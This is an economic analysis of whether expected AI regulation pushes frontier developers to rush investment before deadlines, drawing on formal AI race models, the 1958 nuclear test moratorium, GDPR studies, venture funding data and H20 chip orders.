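Suppose the government may introduce a rule next year, with probability p, that adds 40 to the cost of a project and exempts anything already built. A developer that waits will build only if its project turns out well, which happens half the time, so it has a 50% chance of paying the extra 40 if the rule arrives. Waiting together is therefore worth 25 − 20p to each developer, while building alone is still worth 20. Once p exceeds 0.25, building alone is worth more and the developers no longer both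 wait, whereas the single firm built early only if p was above 0.75.

More generally, a lone builder that takes customers worth g from its rival (10 in the table) gains 10 + g. Waiting together is no longer stable once p exceeds (15 − g)/20, so each one-unit increase in g lowers the threshold by five percentage points.

Even when the chance of a rule is too low to end joint waiting, it makes joint waiting more fragile, because a developer needs less suspicion that its rival will build before it builds too. The last column of this table shows how likely a developer must think its rival is to build before building is the better choice.

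| Chance of the rule | Each gains if both wait | Gain from building alone | Suspicion needed to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 20 | 50% |
| 10% | 23 | 20 | 35% |
| 20% | 21 | 20 | 14% |
| 25% | 20 | 20 | 0% |

This assumes that a developer left behind would drop its project if the rule arrived, and so gains 5 − 5p. With a 20% chance of the rule, a rumour that the rival has ordered turbines could be enough to make both developers invest early.

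Competition strengthens the effect of a rule only up to a point. Suppose a lone builder gains 30 instead of 20. Building is then better whatever the rival does, since it yields 30 rather than 25 if the rival waits and 10 rather than 5 if the rival builds. Both developers build immediately and gain 10 each, although they would have gained 25 each if both had waited. They do this even if nobody expects a rule, so expecting one doesn't make them build any sooner.

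Without an exemption, an expected rule slows the developers down. In the original example, building is worth 20 − 40p to a developer that builds alone and 10 − 40p to each developer if both build. Once p exceeds 1/7, waiting is better whatever the rival does, so the rule removes the fear of being left behind. If a lone builder gains 30 instead of 20, one developer builds and the other stays out when p is between 1/7 and 1/4, and neither builds when p is above 1/4.

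Frontier developers could be close to either version of the example. If a late release is as expensive as Dean W. Ball argues, a developer that releases first probably takes a lot from its rivals. But a developer that builds data centres first takes few customers from its rivals when there are more customers than the industry can serve. It might instead take chips or a grid connection that a rival needed, which would have much the same effect.

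### Models of AI races

Economists and philosophers have built formal models of AI races for about a decade. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that each decide how much safety to give up for speed. In this model, the danger can grow when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Each team chooses only once, so none can respond to a rival slowing down. *To Regulate or Not* (Han et al., 2019) models a population of developers who tend to copy the most successful strategy. Developers who ignored safety won when the race was short, and regulation did not always improve outcomes. Both models are about how carefully developers work, so they are of little use for predicting when developers invest.

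Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, brings preemption into the race to build artificial general intelligence. Two players decide whether to launch a system that is safe with probability π. A safe system is worth V to whoever launches it first and nothing to the other. An unsafe one causes a catastrophe that costs each of them D. With I as the cost of the investment, the payoffs are:

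- Launch first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follow: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out, and a player launches as soon as V reaches I/π. If I is 10, D is 100 and the system is 80% likely to be safe, a player launches once V reaches 12.5, although it expects to lose money unless V is at least 37.5. The two players together expect to lose unless V is at least 62.5. Doubling D would raise these break-even values to 62.5 and 112.5, but the players would still launch at 12.5. Tan calls the range in which a player launches despite expecting a loss the "suicide region".

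This result depends on Tan's assumption that if one player doesn't launch, the rival will launch a system that is just as dangerous, so holding back prevents nothing. Tan leaves out the possibility that both wait while safety research makes the system less dangerous because, he argues, the race has already begun and each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. He contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND, in which the players choose before the race starts and can cooperate if the expected loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first.

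*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that respond to each other. Each improves its technology at a constant speed until it decides to stop, and it can't start again. The leading firm's progress may trigger a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over. If the danger is small compared with the profits from further progress, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does. If the danger is large, each firm wants to stop only if the other stops too.

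When firms can see at once whether a rival has stopped, they end the race within a predictable range. They continue for at least as long as a firm would if its rival had never made any progress, and at most until a firm level with its rival would stop if it believed the rival was about to stop. With one set of illustrative values, these limits are about 1.9 and 3.5 units of time. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, they may race until disaster strikes, because neither can count on the other to respond quickly.

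*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a numerical model of a race between three labs. The race begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Labs that finish earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

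| | Share spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Same share for all, chosen to suit them jointly | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Same, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The first row is an assumption. Its 18 months and 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the labs would race at that speed. The other rows are results, but they depend heavily on the scenario. If the chance of catastrophe in the race is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule reduces it by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

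Gan also works out why the labs are so unwilling to slow down. He adds up the monthly risk over the whole race and asks how much of that total one month of delay must remove before a lab accepts it. For a racing lab, the answer is:

Nr + κ(N − 1)s

Suppose there are three labs (N = 3), the monthly discount rate r is 0.25%, the prize makes up half of the industry's value (s = 0.5), and κ, which measures how much an early arrival improves a lab's chance of winning, is 0.075. A lab deciding alone would then accept a month of delay only if it reduced risk by at least 8.3%. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of this threshold and discounting for 0.25 points. The other 0.5 points arise because each lab counts only a third of the risk that its own speed creates. Labs following a common rule would accept a month of delay that reduced risk by just 0.25%.

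In the model, when two labs compete, each uses 11% of its computing power for capability research and the race takes nearly 28 months. With four labs, the share rises to 95%, the model's maximum, and the race takes under 15 months. So if an expected rule drove some developers out, those that remained might slow down.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a single lab that must keep its monthly risk below a limit. The "deadline" in the title is a limit on delay, not the date on which a rule starts. The lab may not reach any stage of development more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up. One way to meet both conditions is to spend a year entirely on safety research and then follow the original plan 12 months late. By then the lab's computing power has quadrupled, so capability research needs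 only 12.5% of it instead of 50%. This works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the scenario assumes. Below 57%, no plan can meet both conditions.

The lab in this model keeps adding chips while it pauses its capability research, so a rule that delays research need not delay investment. But Gan assumes that computing power grows at the same rate under every rule, so the model can't show whether a lab would buy chips sooner if it expected a rule.

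These four recent models support the idea that competition makes developers hurry, but none includes a rule that developers expect but do not yet have to follow. The models support the claim about deadlines only if one adds such a rule, and each has a feature that would limit the rule's effect.

| Model | What developers choose | Rules considered | What limits a rush before a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
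| Tan | Whether to launch first | Liability and prize-sharing, in force at launch | They already launch as early as going first pays |
| Fudenberg and Koh | When to stop for good | None | Their speed is fixed |
| Gan, on three labs | One research share for the whole race | A common share from the start | They can't change their share before a date |
| Gan, on one lab | The lab follows a set plan | A risk limit from the start | The lab has no rival in the model |

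Tan's model shows that a deadline may do little to speed up launches. Suppose that from next year the first player to launch will owe 50 if its system proves unsafe. This raises the launch threshold from 12.5 to 25. The deadline would not hasten the launch of a system now worth 20, because in the model the player would already have launched it when it was worth 12.5. The players are like the two developers in the example who each gain 30 by building alone.

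### Getting ahead before everyone slows down

The three-lab model suggests another reason to hurry, which Gan doesn't discuss. If a common rule slows every lab equally, a lab that is ahead when the rule takes effect stays ahead. Its lead also lasts longer, because its rivals need more time to close the same gap.

If one lab is three months ahead of two equally advanced rivals, its chance of winning the prize at Gan's value of κ is 39%, compared with 33% if it had no lead. If a rule then halves everyone's speed, the rivals need about six months to reach the point where the leader was, and the leader's chance rises to 44%. This ignores growth in computing power, which would narrow the gap. A lab that expected the rule would therefore gain more from a lead than one that didn't, even without an exemption, because the rule slows only future progress.

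However, a short sprint produces only a small lead. In the model, research speed rises only with the square root of the computing power a lab uses for it. A lab that raised research from 50% to 95% of its computing power would advance about 38% faster but would have to stop serving customers. After three months it would have gained roughly one month. If the rule then halved everyone's speed, its chance of winning would be about 37%. If all three labs sprinted, none would gain a lead and each would lose three months of revenue.

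The model holds each lab's total computing power fixed, but labs with a long window could do better by buying more chips or building another data centre. Whether these would be ready before the rule took effect would depend on their lead times.

### Rules that bind only some developers

A rule may cover only the largest developers, or only those in one country. Take the two developers again, where building alone is worth 20, and suppose the rule would apply only to developer A. If the rule is 40% likely and exempts existing projects, waiting is worth only 17 to A, so A builds. Developer B would have preferred to wait, but it builds too because it expects A to build. An expected rule can therefore bring forward investment by firms it will never cover. Comparing covered firms with uncovered ones, as several studies of other industries did, would understate how much investment the rule brought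 forward.

Without an exemption, the same rule can put B ahead. Suppose building alone is worth 30. A would rather wait for the rule, and B builds at once because it no longer has to worry about A. B gains 30 and A is left with 3 on average. Total investment this year is lower than it would have been without the rule, but B makes all of it, so investment would be concentrated in one firm without being bunched in time.

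Restraining one developer also reduces risk much less than restraining all of them. If one of the three labs in Gan's race cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. Whether rivals slow down at all depends on the size of the prize compared with the rest of their business. If the prize is small, a little restraint by one lab makes the others speed up slightly.

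A developer may be especially keen to act before a rule takes effect if the rule exempts a rival it distrusts. In Tan's model, a player that believes its own system is safer than its rival's has another reason to go first, because this seems to reduce the risk of catastrophe. If it thinks its system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 75%, it launches at 6.25 instead of 12.5. A greater fear of catastrophe makes it launch even sooner. Such a player might see a rule that bound only itself as dangerous and hurry to finish before the rule applied.

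Governments face a similar problem with foreign rivals. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is only four to eight months ahead of the next one. A government that accepted this estimate would hesitate to impose a rule that delayed its own developers by much longer than that, unless the rival country did the same. Developers know this too, and may think a strict national rule is unlikely, in which case they would have little reason to hurry.

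### Rules that let developers slow down together

When a lone builder gains 30, both developers build and gain 10 each, although each would gain 25 if both waited. If the government charges 6 to anyone who builds this year, a lone builder gains 24, which is less than 25. If both build, each gains 4, which is less than the 5 it would gain by waiting while the other built. So both wait, each gains 25, and neither pays the charge. The rule leaves both developers better off, which may be why Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would back a pause if every competitor joined it.

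To help developers wait, the charge has to apply immediately. If the government announces it this year but applies it only to projects begun next year, a developer that builds alone now still gains 30, so both developers build.

Developers also need to know whether their rivals are complying. Fudenberg and Koh examine this by allowing for the possibility that a rival will never stop. Firms that trust each other very little always race. With more trust, they can agree to stop at the same time, and with still more, a firm may be willing to stop first.

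Better monitoring can make it harder for rival firms to stop together. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. With the model's illustrative values, the firms can stop together if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, they can't, because each prefers to keep going until it has seen the other stop. If it takes less than 0.6 units, they can stop together again, because a firm that stops first can expect a willing rival to respond quickly. A rule that introduced moderately good inspections could therefore make a voluntary slowdown harder, although a legal requirement to stop would rely less on trust.

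Voluntary commitments on safety may not slow the race either. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and outside audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it leaves each lab with the same reason to go fast. If the audits led every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe in his scenario would fall from 75% to about 54%, but the labs would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, taking the additional computing power from customers.

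In Gan's model, if every lab immediately published all its capability findings, none could get ahead, and labs would choose the same slow pace as under a common speed limit. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign competitors could use whatever the labs released.

### The nuclear tests of 1958

In 1958, the United States and the Soviet Union faced a joint halt to nuclear testing with a known start date. On 22 August, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban were due to open in Geneva, as long as the Soviet Union did not test either. The halt would apply to the explosions themselves, so each side had about ten weeks to test and could keep whatever it learned.

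Both sides hurried. Between 12 September and 30 October, the United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada, more than its total for all of 1957. The Soviet Union had announced its own suspension in March but resumed testing at the end of September and continued until 3 November, three days after the talks began. From 1957 to 1958, the annual total rose from 32 to 77 for the United States and from 16 to 34 for the Soviet Union. Neither country tested in 1959 or 1960.

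The annual totals exaggerate what happened in the window. The United States carried out 35 of its tests in the Pacific before Eisenhower made his offer. Governments had been discussing a test ban for some time, though, so the window in which they expected one may have opened well before August. Many of the Nevada tests were also small, and some were done only to check that a weapon wouldn't explode by accident.

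The spike-and-slump test can't show how many of these nuclear tests the two governments had merely brought forward, because the moratorium itself reduced testing to zero. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States soon followed. In 1962 the Americans carried out nearly 100 tests and the Soviets nearly 80. If the rush had only used up tests planned for the following years, one might have expected fewer tests when testing resumed. But relations had worsened by then and both sides had new weapons to try out, which may also explain the high totals.

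The episode supports the idea that competitors rush before a halt even when it will bind them equally and both have reasons to want it. It is less helpful on investment, because both governments already had the weapons and the test sites and could act within weeks. The closest equivalent in AI would be a race to finish training runs before a pause, since a developer would keep the trained model just as each government kept its test results. Ten weeks would be far too short to build a data centre.

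## Why a short window can favour the largest firms

A rush before a deadline concentrates investment in large firms only if they have some advantage that small ones lack. They may be the only ones able to build before the deadline. Their exempt capacity may also become more valuable once newcomers face the rule, and compliance costs may burden small firms more.

### Who can finish in time

A developer that wants a working data centre within a year must already have secured most of the money, chips and power it needs. A company with plenty of cash and a half-built, grid-connected site can pay its contractors to work faster. A newcomer that first asks a utility for power when the government announces the rule may wait about four years.

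Existing relationships with suppliers also help the largest firms. NVIDIA's four or five largest customers made up about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to company statements that Epoch AI collected. When chips are sold out, NVIDIA has a commercial reason to supply these customers first. Google depends less on NVIDIA than the other large firms do. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds around 25% of the AI computing power sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of that comes from chips Google designs itself.

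Smaller firms can partly get around these obstacles by renting. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. A lab with a signed lease could use an exempt data centre that it could not have built in time. Ownership of computing capacity may therefore become more concentrated than its use.

But large firms that merely invest earlier gain share temporarily. The gain lasts only if the capacity they built early gives them some advantage later.

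### Why exempt capacity can become more valuable

Suppose again that a rule adds $1 billion to the lifetime cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, which costs about $30 billion to build. If demand keeps growing, somebody has to build new sites under the rule, and customers have to pay enough to cover the extra $1 billion. The owner of an exempt site can charge the same price without bearing that cost, and so earns up to $1 billion more per gigawatt, or about 3% of what the site cost to build. That gain probably wouldn't decide who leads the industry.

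A rule that prevents a lot of construction would matter more. Suppose the leaders own 60 of the industry's 100 units of capacity, and newcomers are catching up. Without a rule, the leaders would build 20 more units and the newcomers 30, so the leaders' share would fall to 53%. If the rule halves everyone's construction, the leaders build 10 and the newcomers 15, and the leaders' share falls only to 56%. The rule treats all new sites alike, but it slows the newcomers' progress because most of the leaders' capacity is already built.

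Newcomers could still rent exempt capacity at a higher price, but its owner may also be a competitor. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, points out that the same technology company can provide infrastructure, develop models, invest in other developers and compete with its own customers. A cloud company with scarce exempt sites might keep them for its own models, although it would lose the rental income.

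### The same compliance bill for a large and a small firm

Suppose a rule requires every developer, whatever its size, to spend $10 million a year on documentation, testing and lawyers. A firm with revenue of $50 million spends 20% of it on compliance, while a firm with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.02%. If the small firm previously had a 15% profit margin, the rule turns its $7.5 million profit into a $2.5 million loss.

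This result depends on the cost being fixed. If complying cost 1% of revenue, or a set amount per chip, the rule would burden both firms in proportion to their size. Most real rules probably impose both fixed costs and costs that grow with the firm.

A fixed cost favours large firms even if nobody rushes. It can still affect investment during the window, because investors look ahead. An investor deciding in 2027 whether to fund a start-up will consider the bills it faces from 2028. Funding could therefore shift towards large firms before anyone has spent any money on compliance.

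### Raising rivals' costs

A large firm may even welcome a rule that costs it money. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) shows how a dominant firm can profit by raising its competitors' costs. Driving a competitor out by cutting prices means losing money now in the hope of higher profits later, and the large firm loses the most because it sells the most. Raising a competitor's costs is profitable immediately, even if the competitor survives, because the competitor produces less and the large firm can charge more or sell more. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard that shuts rivals out and costs the dominant firm almost nothing.

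The large firm gains if the market price rises by more than its own average cost. In simplified notation, this happens when:

ΔMC / ΔAC > 1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × η)

ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' cost of supplying one more unit, and ΔAC is the increase in the large firm's average cost. σ is the large firm's market share, ε measures how strongly customers respond to price, and η measures how strongly the small firms respond to it.

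If the large firm has 60% of the market, ε is 1 and η is 2, the right side is 2.25. A rule that costs the large firm $1 per unit therefore benefits it if rivals' costs rise by more than $2.25 per unit. If customers care much less about price, so that ε is 0.2, the threshold falls to $1.25. But a firm with 90% of the market and the original values would need its rivals' costs to rise by more than $6, because such small rivals have little effect on the price. The most dominant firms are therefore not always the ones that gain most easily from this strategy.

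The $10 million compliance bill, by contrast, doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer, so it helps the large firm only if it drives rivals out or keeps new ones from entering. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2016) shows that a large firm can profit from excluding rivals this way even if its own fixed costs rise by as much as theirs or more. Suppose a leader earns $100 million a year and two small rivals earn $8 million each. A rule that costs each firm $10 million makes both rivals leave. If the leader wins customers worth $15 million from them, it gains $5 million overall.

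None of this proves that large firms are behind a given rule. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, found little conclusive evidence that the desire to hurt competitors was the sole explanation for safety or environmental rules. A rule can protect the public and enrich some producers at the same time. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz suggest a test that can rule out a firm's anticompetitive motive but can't prove it. If a rule couldn't plausibly raise the price by more than it raises a firm's average cost, it can't be explained as that firm's attempt to gain at its rivals' expense.

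The record in AI is mixed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI openly called for licensing powerful models in 2023, and licensing is a classic way to keep newcomers out. It also reports that the major developers already do much of what the new laws require, so these laws cost them little extra. But lawmakers dropped mandatory outside evaluations from the California and New York laws amid industry opposition, and Anthropic proposed rules that would apply only to the largest developers. One would not expect that opposition or that proposal from companies trying to burden small competitors.

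### Website suppliers under the GDPR

The best evidence on whether a broad technology rule favours large firms comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. This two-year window was long, but companies couldn't exempt their old practices by acting early. The GDPR therefore provides useful evidence on compliance costs, but little on races to build exempt capacity.

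Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics, videos and similar services. Their sample combined the 2,000 most visited sites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world, for a total of more than 27,000 distinct sites. Between late May and early December 2018, they scanned each homepage up to 14 times, appearing as a visitor from France, and recorded which suppliers' domains the browser contacted.

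One week after enforcement began, the average site had cut its number of suppliers by 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Sites preferred to keep large suppliers. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google's.

Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all firms' market shares. It runs from near 0, for many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. The index for the whole market rose from 146 to 171 in a week.

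| Type of supplier | Change in concentration after one week | Change by early December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All suppliers | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | +3.8% | −3.6% |

Google and Facebook account for the whole of the initial increase. Without them, concentration among the remaining suppliers fell by 6%.

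The effect had almost disappeared within about six months, except in advertising, which regulators had criticised the most. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have returned to their old suppliers because breaking the rule seemed safe. The number of suppliers per site had also been growing for years, which would have hidden part of a lasting decline. Sites outside Europe also changed their behaviour, so Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group and therefore trust the one-week results most.

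The timing doesn't fit well with the idea that firms concentrate before a rule applies. About three quarters of the drop in suppliers came within days of the deadline, and sites' use of suppliers had been growing during the year before it. The websites also chose the large suppliers themselves, perhaps because these seemed legally safer, so compliance costs for small suppliers don't fully explain the shift. A similar preference could affect AI if business customers expect a well-known developer to handle new rules better.

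Other effects of the GDPR lasted longer. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) followed 6,387 websites and found that weekly visits had fallen by 4.9% after three months and 10% after 18 months. The smallest sites were among those that lost the most, although nearly a quarter of all sites gained. The losses grew as regulators enforced the law, rather than at the deadline. A review of the research, *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), describes interviews with 12 practitioners who thought large organisations could manage compliance but smaller ones risked being overwhelmed. Their view fits the example of the $10 million bill, though 12 interviews are limited evidence.

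### Venture funding under the GDPR

Investors' reactions bear more directly on AI investment. *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared funding deals for young technology companies in the EU, the United States and the rest of the world from 2014 to 2019. After enforcement of the GDPR began, the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States. First funding rounds fell by 17.8%.

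Young companies suffered most. INFORMS, the study's publisher, reports in its summary, *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a relative fall of 30.3% for companies up to three years old and 34% for early-stage deals. The effects were strongest in the first six months, and some continued into 2019, when the data end.

In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, the same economists report that investors reacted considerably less between 2016 and 2018, while they were waiting for the rule, than after enforcement began. Deals for companies that sell to consumers had already fallen significantly before enforcement, but deals for companies that sell to businesses had not. So at least some investors anticipated the rule and held back from the companies most exposed to it.

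Deals by foreign investors also fell more than deals by investors from the company's own country, by 22.2% relative to the United States compared with 12.1%, perhaps because local investors understood better how their regulators would apply the law. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), a later study with a tighter design, compared industries that rely heavily on personal data with industries that don't, on both sides of the Atlantic. In the data-heavy European industries, funding rounds with American but no European investors fell by 19.2% in relative terms.

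These comparisons may overstate how much funding Europe lost. Suppose each side had 100 deals and the GDPR moved ten from Europe to America. Europe would have lost 10% of its deals, but its total would be 18% below America's. The comparison with the rest of the world found a similarly large effect, which makes overstatement less of a worry. The studies also count deals and don't measure the largest firms' share of anything. Less money for young companies probably helps established ones in the long run, but these data can't show that it did.

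### Rules that spare small developers

The GDPR applies to companies of all sizes, but many AI laws apply only to large ones. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes frontier developers publish their safety plans, puts its main duties on developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. CSIS reports that New York's RAISE Act and a Massachusetts bill use the same thresholds.

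Under such a rule, the firm with revenue of $50 million pays nothing and the firm with $50 billion pays 0.02% of its revenue. This removes the disadvantage for small firms, but 0.02% is too little to give them a real advantage. Firms just above the limit are worst off. For a developer with revenue of $500 million, the $10 million bill is 2% of revenue, a hundred times the largest firm's rate. A firm approaching the limit may have some reason to stay under it for another year, though not a strong one if it is growing fast.

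Other laws set lower thresholds. The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties to general-purpose models trained with at least 10^25 operations, and basic documentation and copyright duties to those trained with at least 10^23. Using Epoch AI's estimates, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. The true counts are probably higher because developers often keep these numbers secret. A Michigan bill would cover developers that spent over $5 million on computing for a model and over $100 million on all their models within a year. As training runs grow, more small developers will cross any fixed computing limit, but a revenue limit will continue to exempt them.

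If a size threshold limits the rule to the largest developers, only they can gain by acting before it takes effect. Their share of investment could then rise during the window even if the rule gave them no lasting advantage.

### Have investors abandoned the leaders?

Fear of regulation could also push money away from the leading developers, since they are the most obvious targets. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) makes a broader version of this argument. In February 2026, the US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and excluded it from government contracts. Grogan thinks this sped up investors' existing shift from companies that train large models to companies that build products with them. He argues that scale gives no lasting protection, citing DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that matched a leading American one at a reported training cost of under $6 million.

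Since then, however, Anthropic's valuation has risen. Grogan notes that a funding round in February valued the company at $380 billion. By the end of June, its latest known valuation was $965 billion, according to PitchBook (2026), which tracks private investment. It also reports that Anthropic had raised $124.3 billion in venture capital to date and OpenAI $181.9 billion. If the designation frightened investors at all, something else mattered much more to them. But the dispute involved a single company, so it's a poor guide to how investors would react to a strict rule covering every leading developer.

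### How money, chips and computing power are distributed

Investors put $698.3 billion into start-ups worldwide in the first three quarters of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier (Kommersant, *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд*, 2026). The number of deals fell by 23% (Dominguez, *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*, 2026). In the United States, AI companies received 82.7% of the $515.8 billion invested over the same nine months.

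According to PitchBook, the five largest deals made up 73.2% of the $267.2 billion invested in the US in the first quarter. OpenAI's $122 billion round alone made up 46%.

AI's share can change quickly because single deals are so large. It was 86% in the first half of the year, or $355.9 billion out of $412.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026). Subtracting these amounts from Dominguez's nine-month figures leaves about 69% for the third quarter, if the two sets are comparable. AI's worldwide share that quarter was almost two thirds, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). A single record quarter therefore may not mean that investors were rushing to beat a rule.

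Ownership of computing power is also concentrated, and changes more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%. The estimate doesn't cover every chip, and it converts different chips into a common unit that only roughly reflects how useful they are.

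The leading labs use much less of this capacity than the cloud companies own. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole, so the labs' share may grow.

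### Concentration without any expected rule

Large firms would have big advantages in AI even if nobody expected regulation. A developer has to pay for chips, data, staff and electricity before it knows whether anyone will buy the model. Marciniak explains that a company with its own cloud business can reserve scarce processors, spread its fixed costs over many services and build its model into software that people already use.

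Computing costs, like compliance costs, take a larger share of a smaller developer's revenue. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research computing in 2024, 500 times the $10 million compliance cost. If developers needed to spend that much to compete at the frontier, it would take half the revenue of one earning $10 billion and a tenth of the revenue of one earning $50 billion. The cost of writing and publishing a safety plan hardly matters by comparison. Only a much more expensive rule, or one that blocked new data centres, could have a similar effect on who can compete.

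The shift of venture money towards larger funds also favours large deals. PitchBook's *AI Megadeals and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025) reports that funds of $500 million or more hold 58.7% of the money that venture investors have raised but not yet invested, up from 39.9% a decade earlier. Funds that large can't easily invest their money in small start-ups. Marciniak notes, however, that rented computing power, smaller models and models that anyone can download make it easier for new firms to enter.

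The cloud companies' share gives little support to the idea that expected rules are driving concentration. It rose by eight percentage points between early 2024 and the end of 2025, while the likelihood of strict US rules rose and fell. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a much stricter bill than SB 53, in September 2024. The Trump administration opposed state AI laws throughout 2025, although California and New York still adopted milder ones. If fear of strict rules had been the main cause, the cloud companies' share should have grown faster before the veto than after it. Epoch AI's quarterly figures could show whether it did, but buyers order chips long before they receive them, so any effect of the veto would appear late.

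## Chip orders and data centre applications before restrictions

Companies have hurried to act before some restrictions on AI chips and data centres. In early 2025, Chinese technology companies ordered almost a year's worth of NVIDIA chips in three months. In June 2026, developers applied for nearly as many Arizona tax breaks in two weeks as they had in the previous 13 years. But suppliers may not fill these orders and applicants may not build, and in both cases much less hardware or money moved than these figures suggest.

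### The rush to order H20 chips

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. NVIDIA responded with weaker chips that stayed within the limits, first the H800 and then, after the government tightened the rules, the H20. KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, a reprint of a Nikkei Asia article, puts the H20 at about a tenth of the power of NVIDIA's H100 for training AI models. The H20 was better suited to running trained models, and it sold well in China.

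ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing in 2024 for the possibility that the US would restrict the H20 too. They asked NVIDIA to deliver about a million of the chips, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May 2025. One of KrASIA's sources valued these rush orders at more than $12 billion. The Information, a technology news site, reports that these three and other Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth in the first three months of 2025.

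NVIDIA's sales in China were $17 billion over the previous financial year, so Chinese companies ordered nearly four times as much in one quarter as they had bought in an average quarter of that year. The comparison is rough because the $17 billion covers all of NVIDIA's products and counts sales rather than orders.

On 9 April 2025, the US government told NVIDIA that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The licence requirement applied when the chip was exported, so a company that had ordered in March but received nothing gained nothing by ordering early. According to NVIDIA's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), the government gave no grace period for selling existing stock. The company's results allow orders to be compared with deliveries (NVIDIA, 2025).

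| H20 chips for China | Value |
|---|---|
| Orders reported for January–March 2025 | At least $16 billion |
| Sales from 27 January to 9 April | $4.6 billion |
| Further sales blocked before the quarter ended on 27 April | $2.5 billion |
| Sales lost from the forecast for the next quarter | About $8 billion |

The last three figures add up to $15.1 billion, which makes the reported $16 billion more credible. The two totals aren't exactly comparable, because some of the early deliveries probably filled orders from 2024, and NVIDIA's forecast may have included new orders. Even so, the buyers probably received less than a third of what they had ordered.

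The rush is hard to see in NVIDIA's overall sales to China. Voronoi's *Nvidia Quarterly Revenue by Geographic Region (Q1 2015–Q1 2025)* (2025) shows $5.5 billion billed to China in the quarter that ended in April 2025, about 30% more than in an average quarter of the year before. But NVIDIA's worldwide revenue rose by about 35% on the same basis. If NVIDIA had also delivered the blocked $2.5 billion, its sales to China would have been nearly double the earlier average, so a surge in deliveries seems to have been under way when the government stopped it.

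The stockpile from those months was probably modest too. KrASIA's source puts a year's supply at $12 billion, so $4.6 billion would buy four to five months' worth of chips. Because the chips arrived over about two and a half months, the companies could have set aside at most a little over two months' supply, unless they were leaving other chips unused. They may have built up more in 2024.

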